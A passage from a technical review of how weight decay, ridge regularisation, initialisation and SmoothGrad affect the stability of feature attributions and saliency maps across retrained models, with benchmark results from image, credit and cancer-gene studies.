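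In an ordinary ReLU layer with a single output, each hidden unit receives every feature. Apart from the bias terms, weight decay then acts like a lasso penalty across hidden units, where the penalty on each unit is proportional to the length of its incoming weight vector times the absolute value of its outgoing weight. Different combinations of units can reach the same penalised loss, so the objective lacks the strong convexity that limits how much a ridge fit can change when a training example is replaced.

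Normalisation layers further weaken the link between a network's weights and the function it computes. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of a unit's input over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. If all the incoming weights double, the standard deviation doubles and the output stays the same. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) shows that an L2 penalty on such weights cannot make the function simpler, because the weights can always shrink without changing the predictions. Shrinking them also leaves the gradients of the predictions with respect to the input unchanged.

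The penalty still affects training, because a gradient step of a given size turns a short weight vector further than a long one. For plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖², where η is the nominal rate, so halving the weights quadruples it. Random gradients lengthen the weights while decay shortens them. According to van Laarhoven, the length settles at a value proportional to the fourth root of the ratio of η to the penalty. The effective learning rate is then proportional to the square root of the product of η and the penalty, so quadrupling the penalty doubles the effective rate. The paper prints the quotient instead of this product.

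This could make explanations less stable. On HELOC, Meyer and colleagues found that gradients changed more on retraining when the learning rate was higher, the batches were smaller or the original network was trained for longer. Together, the two results suggest that stronger weight decay in a normalised network might move the explanations further apart, but neither study tests this. In van Laarhoven's experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the penalty had almost no effect on test error when the weights were reset to length one after every step, unless the penalty was very large.

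Weight decay can still shrink the final layer, which usually has no normalisation after it. Multiplying that layer by a constant rescales the whole gradient but does not change how the features rank.

### Different starting points

A network's loss can have many separate minima, and the random starting weights help determine which one training reaches. Meyer and colleagues kept this source of variation out of their experiments by reusing the same starting weights. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured this variation directly for image classifiers in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023). Explanations of image classifiers are usually saliency maps, with one attribution per pixel.

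Researchers trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The training data stayed the same, while the starting weights and the order of the examples varied. The networks' accuracy ranged from 87.4% to 89.1%. For each image, the researchers calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the length of the average gradient by the length of the vector of the gradient's standard deviations at each pixel across networks. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so shrinkage can't improve it.

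The ratio averaged 0.59, which means that the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. Other methods varied widely:

| Explanation method | Signal-to-noise ratio, ResNet18 on Imagenette |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 |
| Plain gradient | 0.59 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 |
| LIME | 1.00 |
| GradCAM, top layer | 2.36 |

GradCAM does well partly because it works on a late layer of the network and produces a coarse map. Woerl and colleagues also found that wider networks had less noise and deeper ones had more. Adding ReLU or another nonlinearity to a small network lowered the ratio sharply. Replacing batch normalisation with another kind of normalisation hardly changed the ratio (0.694 and 0.702).

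Fixing the starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83. If these averages applied to a single image, the starting weights would account for about an eighth of the variance, and other randomness in training would account for the rest. A lender who reuses the starting weights, as Meyer and colleagues did, would therefore remove only a small part of the noise.

Woerl and colleagues propose averaging the saliency maps from independently trained networks, much as DASH averages feature importance. Averaging over 30 networks raises the ratio by a factor of 5.5. The average describes what such networks tend to learn from the data, so it suits a scientist looking for patterns better than a lender who has to explain one particular network's decision. Woerl and colleagues did not vary weight decay, so their results don't show how much of this noise it could remove.

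### Smoothing the explanation

SmoothGrad changes the explanation and leaves the network alone. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. If the noise z is normal with standard deviation s in each feature, an identity known as Stein's lemma gives

average of ∇f(x + z) = average of z·f(x + z), divided by s²

The right-hand side contains only outputs, so if two networks' outputs differ by at most η at every input, their smoothed gradients differ by at most 0.8η/s. With η = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the limit is 0.08. Plain gradients have no such limit, as the earlier example with a rapid wave showed. With smoothing, stable predictions therefore guarantee stable gradients, as long as the networks also agree on the noisy inputs.

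The drawback is that the smoothed gradient describes a neighbourhood of the applicant rather than the applicant's own case. Two applicants who are much closer together than s get nearly the same explanation, even if the network treats them differently. As s grows, the explanations for all applicants converge.

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study this trade-off for image classifiers. For networks trained by gradient descent on one example at a time, they bound how much a saliency map can change when one training example changes. The bound depends on the number of training steps and on products of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. They also prove that the distance between the smoothed and original maps is at most proportional to s.

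Weight decay could lower these products. If it reduced each of five layer norms by 10%, their product would fall by 41%. However, the product is also an upper limit on the length of the gradient, so weight decay would again lower the limits on both the change and the explanation.

The bound is also very loose. For a network with five layers of norm 1, inputs no longer than 1, smooth activation and loss functions, and a learning rate of 0.1 divided by the step number, the stability bound is about 63 after one pass through 500,000 examples. No gradient in this network can be longer than 1, so two gradients can differ by at most 2. Doubling the smoothing noise level s lowers the bound by only 1.7%, because s is raised to a very small power in the formula.

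The experiments give better evidence for smoothing. Ye and Farnia trained two copies of ResNet50 on separate halves of a million ImageNet photographs and compared their 500 most important pixels for the same images. The Jaccard overlap rose from 0.061 with plain gradients to 0.122 with smoothed ones, or from roughly 57 shared pixels to 109. Two random sets of 500 pixels would share about five. For integrated gradients, smoothing raised the overlap from 0.085 to 0.163.

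Even after smoothing, the two networks shared only about a fifth of their most important pixels. This is far less agreement than SmoothGrad achieved on the tabular data, but the tests differ in many ways, including the number of features and the size of the change in the training data. Ye and Farnia kept weight decay at 0.001 throughout, so they can't show how it compares with smoothing or whether the two work well together.

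### Newer training methods and larger networks

Some researchers have tried to improve gradients by changing how the network learns. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, from March 2026, examines adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly to make them as hard as possible to classify. Adversarial training concentrated the saliency maps on fewer pixels and made them less sensitive to noise in the image. But it also made the maps change more relative to changes in the network's outputs.

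To counter this, the researchers added a layer that blurs the network's features during training. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, adversarial training had raised the plain gradient's score for instability relative to the outputs from 11.0 to 13.1, and blurring reduced it to 11.8. The results with blurring were also worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Sixty-five graduate students rated trust on a five-point scale, with averages of 2.0 for ordinary maps and 3.1 for adversarial training, with or without blurring. On Imagenette, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with both changes. All the stability tests changed the image and kept the network fixed, so they didn't measure the effect of retraining.

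Research on weight decay has focused on the stability of training rather than of attributions. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) ask whether weight decay prevents the weights from oscillating during gradient descent. They track sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss surface, which usually rises during training until the steps begin to overshoot. Weight decay slowed that rise in every architecture they tested. In convolutional networks it also damped the later oscillations, while in simple fully connected ones a strong enough penalty made sharpness level off far below the value the standard formula predicts. With a step size of 0.02 and α = 0.02, for example, it settled near 80 instead of almost 100.

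Lower sharpness does not show that the argument from Meyer and colleagues applies. Their bound depends on the smallest curvature, because the weights can move furthest in the flattest direction, whereas sharpness is the largest curvature. Saether and colleagues connect sharpness to how strongly a network's outputs respond to changes in its weights, but this is closer to prediction stability than to attribution stability, and they don't measure attributions.

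Weight decay can also change which features a network relies on. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tests methods that use attributions during training to steer a network away from misleading features. The success of several methods depended strongly on the amount of weight decay, but weight decay made no difference to one. Success was measured by accuracy, so a network could have learned to use the right features and still given different explanations after retraining.

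As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have varied weight decay in a large language or vision model and measured how its attributions change on retraining. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a related result from ridge regression, fitting 75 weights to different samples of 2,000 prompts. The weights had the same sign in 77% to 80% of cases, and the weight vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. But pairs of samples shared only two to four of the five features with the largest weights (a Jaccard overlap of 0.25 to 0.67).

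## Feature importance across benchmark datasets

The stability of ridge explanations varies widely between datasets. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, measured it on 13 classification and 13 regression datasets, all public, with 7 to 13,244 features. They split each dataset at random 100 times, trained models on 70% of the examples each time, and compared the features that the models ranked highest. Any two of these training sets share about 70% of their examples, so the test is milder than retraining on entirely new data.

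For ridge regression and its classification counterpart, logistic ridge, the researchers ranked features by the absolute size of their coefficients. They also tested the lasso, linear support vector machines (SVMs), tree-based models and neural networks, along with SHAP and permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values increases a model's error.

### Scoring the top ten features

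Their main measure, average overlap, gives extra weight to the top of the list. If A_d and B_d are the d highest-ranked features in two rankings, the score for the top ten is

(1/10) Σ |A_d ∩ B_d|/d

summed from d = 1 to d = 10. The table compares it with top-10 agreement for some simple cases.

| Two top-ten lists | Top-10 agreement | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same features, first two swapped | 100% | 0.90 |
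| Same features in reverse order | 100% | 0.35 |
| Same first five in the same order, no others in common | 50% | 0.82 |
| Same first feature, no others in common | 10% | 0.29 |

The score makes no correction for chance. Two random rankings of p features have an average overlap of about 5.5/p, which is 0.42 for 13 features and 0.0004 for 13,244. High scores are therefore easier to reach on datasets with few features.

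### Results for ridge

Logistic ridge scored 0.806 on PANCAN, which records the activity of 13,244 genes in 761 tumour samples, but only 0.224 on DNase, a set of DNA sequencing data. Both datasets have more features than examples. Two lists that share only their first feature would score higher than logistic ridge did on DNase. Almost every other method also scored below 0.3 on DNase, so the low score is probably due more to the data than to the ridge penalty.

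Linear and tree-based models usually gave more stable rankings than neural networks, and in classification they did best on datasets with many examples. Stability scores were higher in regression than in classification, particularly on mid-sized datasets such as Music, Wine, CPU and Bike. Three of these four have 13 or fewer features, which explains part of the difference. But most methods scored around 0.9 on Wine, well above the 0.42 expected by chance, even though their predictions were only moderately accurate.

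Random forests with permutation importance gave the most consistent rankings overall in both classification and regression. They scored above 0.9 on DNase, where the forests' built-in importance scored below 0.3. Ties are one possible reason for the high score. If a forest has many interchangeable features, shuffling any one of them may not change its accuracy, so many features could get an importance of exactly zero. Software that breaks ties by column order would then return nearly the same ranking every time. Gan and colleagues don't report how many features were tied.

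An L2 penalty does not by itself lead different models to the same feature ranking. Logistic ridge and the linear SVM both use one. They gave the same label in 91.7% of cases on average, but the average overlap between their rankings was only 0.34. The two models have different loss functions, and Gan and colleagues tuned the penalty for logistic ridge but left the SVM at the software's default.

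SHAP rankings were among the least stable when averaged over ridge, random forests and neural networks. It would be surprising if this were true of linear ridge, where a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is |ŵᵢ| times its average distance from its mean. SHAP should rank standardised features with similar distributions almost exactly as |ŵᵢ| does.

Gan and colleagues could have added instability when they combined the SHAP values. They describe averaging each feature's values over all examples, but don't mention taking absolute values first. In a linear model, the signed values ŵᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ) average to zero over the data used to calculate the mean, so a ranking based on signed averages would be mostly noise.

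### Stable predictions and stable rankings

Gan and colleagues also measured prediction stability. For classification, they calculated the entropy of the labels predicted for each example whenever it was in the test set; the entropy is zero if the label never changes. For regression, they used the standard deviation of the predictions. They then tested, within each dataset, whether methods with more stable predictions also had more stable feature rankings.

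The link was significant in four of the 26 datasets: Satellite and Bike in regression, and Statlog and Amphibians in classification. Across datasets, no method showed a significant link between the stability of its rankings and the stability of its predictions after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers run many tests. Logistic ridge had a noticeably positive slope across the classification datasets, but the scores varied too much to rule out chance.

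These tests could easily have missed a real link. With 13 methods per dataset and a correction for 13 datasets, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test with 13 independent points would detect it only about one time in ten. The points are also not independent, because the 13 methods in the default comparison explain only six kinds of model. Ridge coefficients, SHAP on ridge and permutation importance on ridge, for example, all have the same prediction stability.

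Gan and colleagues are right that stable predictions do not guarantee stable explanations, as the example with two records of the same debt also shows. But their results don't show that prediction stability and explanation stability are unrelated. Their comparison is also between different kinds of model, so it can't show whether a larger penalty that makes one model's predictions more stable would also make its explanations more stable.

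### The penalty in the benchmark

Gan and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by five-fold cross-validation within each training set. For linear ridge, scikit-learn's default candidates are λ = 0.1, 1 and 10. On the largest regression dataset, with about 36,700 training examples, even λ = 10 corresponds to α = 0.0003. A penalty this small has little effect unless some features are nearly redundant.

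For logistic ridge, the default search covers ten values of C, the inverse penalty strength, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴. Neighbouring values differ by a factor of nearly eight. If cross-validation picks different values for two splits, the rankings can differ because of the penalty as well as the data. The solver also ran for at most 100 iterations, so some fits may not have converged.

The benchmark does not compare a range of fixed penalties, so it can't isolate the effect of ridge. It also measures feature rankings, which can change even when the bounds on coefficients hold.

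### Varying the penalty on cancer data

In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) directly varied the penalty in logistic regression models that distinguished tumours from normal tissue. The models used the activity of 1,000 genes from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Bensmail fitted them with 100 penalty strengths, from C = 0.001 to C = 1,000, on each of 100 random splits. Within each split, Bensmail trained every model on the same patients and used SHAP and LIME to explain its predictions for the same 200 held-out patients.

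To test how stable the explanations were across splits, Bensmail averaged them within three ranges of C and listed the top 50 genes for each range in each split. The table shows how many genes appeared in at least 70% of these lists.

| Penalty | Models per split | Recurring genes, LIME | Recurring genes, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (C ≤ 0.016) | 20 | 45 | 35 |
| Intermediate | 12 | 37 | 28 |
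| Weak (C > 0.081) | 68 | 30 | 27 |

A stronger penalty gave more reproducible lists under both methods. Uniform shrinkage can't explain this, because it leaves the top 50 unchanged. The strongly penalised models were also more accurate, by 0.21 percentage points on average. Scikit-learn's default for logistic regression, C = 1, was in the weakly penalised group in every split.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the weak group covers about four powers of ten in C and the strong group just over one. The figures also describe averages over several models, so a single model's list may be less reproducible.

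Bensmail does not establish why the strong penalty helped, but the ridge formula suggests a reason. Under a very strong penalty, each coefficient is roughly proportional to that feature's own association with the outcome. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) shows the same pattern in physics data, where the ridge weights approach each feature's correlation with the outcome divided by the penalty. With gene data, this means the fit no longer has to divide weight among correlated genes, a division that can easily change from one sample to the next.

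The genes fit this explanation. Ten of the 12 genes most characteristic of strongly penalised models differed between tumour and normal tissue in the same direction at most of the 30 hospitals and other sites that supplied enough samples, compared with only five of the 12 most characteristic of weakly penalised models. But a gene can be strongly associated with cancer just because it is correlated with another gene, so a reproducible list may not identify the genes that matter most.

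### Stable lists that depend on the penalty

The strong and weak penalties also produced different lists. Their average top-50 lists had a Jaccard overlap of 0.505, or about 34 genes in common. HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 splits with a strong penalty but in none with a weak one. CCK was in the top 50 in two splits with a strong penalty and 87 with a weak one.

These differences can affect which genes researchers study next. Bensmail simulated researchers who average explanations over ten penalties and choose ten genes for follow-up. Moving the centre of the penalty search from C = 0.01 to C = 10 changed average accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. But after Bensmail removed 25 genes common to all three penalty ranges, the two shortlists shared an average of only 2.4 genes.

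Correlation between genes may be why the explanations depend on the penalty. When Bensmail replaced the genes with uncorrelated combinations, the explanations no longer separated into groups. But this step also discarded much of the data, so the result does not prove that correlation was the cause.

*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) reports a similar problem in data on superconductors and glassy materials. Without a penalty, the weights varied widely between bootstrap samples and swung up and down from one feature to the next. Ridge with the paper's α set to 0.1 made them more stable between samples and smoother across features, but the pattern of weights could change drastically with the penalty even when predictive performance hardly changed. The penalty that gives the best predictions is therefore not necessarily the best for interpretation.

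In brain imaging, accuracy was a better guide to stability. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2016) measured stability as the correlation between model weights across validation splits. The choice of penalty mattered more than the choice between logistic regression and an SVM, and more accurate models generally had more stable weights, although some sparse models were exceptions. This differs from Gan and colleagues' result, perhaps because the brain study compared similar linear models and used all the weights rather than only the top ten features.

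### Changing the cases as well as the model

Many benchmarks compute SHAP values on a different set of cases after each split, which can change the feature ranking even if the model stays the same. Bensmail separated the effect of changing the cases from the effect of changing the model by rebuilding a published model of radiation resistance and fitting it to 20 resamples of 915 tumours. The lists of the top 50 features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.887 for one model on two separate groups of 40 patients. The overlap fell to 0.108 for two models on the same 40 patients, so nearly all the disagreement came from the models.

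Caraker and colleagues attribute more of the instability to the test cases. In one experiment, the share of feature pairs with an unstable order fell from 37% to 23% when they kept the test set fixed. But their first set-up had also changed the training data with each seed, so the fall does not isolate the effect of the test cases.

### Other benchmarks in medicine and credit

Clinical risk models also show that stable predictions can hide disagreement about features. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) found that bagging, which trains models on resampled data and averages their predictions, gave the most stable predictions of the methods tested. Yet on data from the Framingham heart study, one model in the ensemble ranked diastolic and systolic blood pressure as the two most important features, while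 some others ranked them near the bottom. The ensemble's own explanation could still be stable, because its Shapley values are the average of the individual models' Shapley values.

In *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring*, Sepúlveda, Baesens and Verdonck (2025) measured how SHAP rankings change when the data change. They conclude that predictive performance alone is not enough to judge a model's reliability. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have varied the ridge penalty in a linear credit model and measured how its attributions change on retraining.

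Any study of how ridge regularisation affects the stability of feature attributions would need a measure that ignores shrinkage. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reliability index equal to 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between explanations before and after a small change, such as retraining with a new seed. With Euclidean distance, halving every attribution would raise a score from 0.50 to 0.67, but the index also works with cosine or rank-based distances, which halving would not affect.
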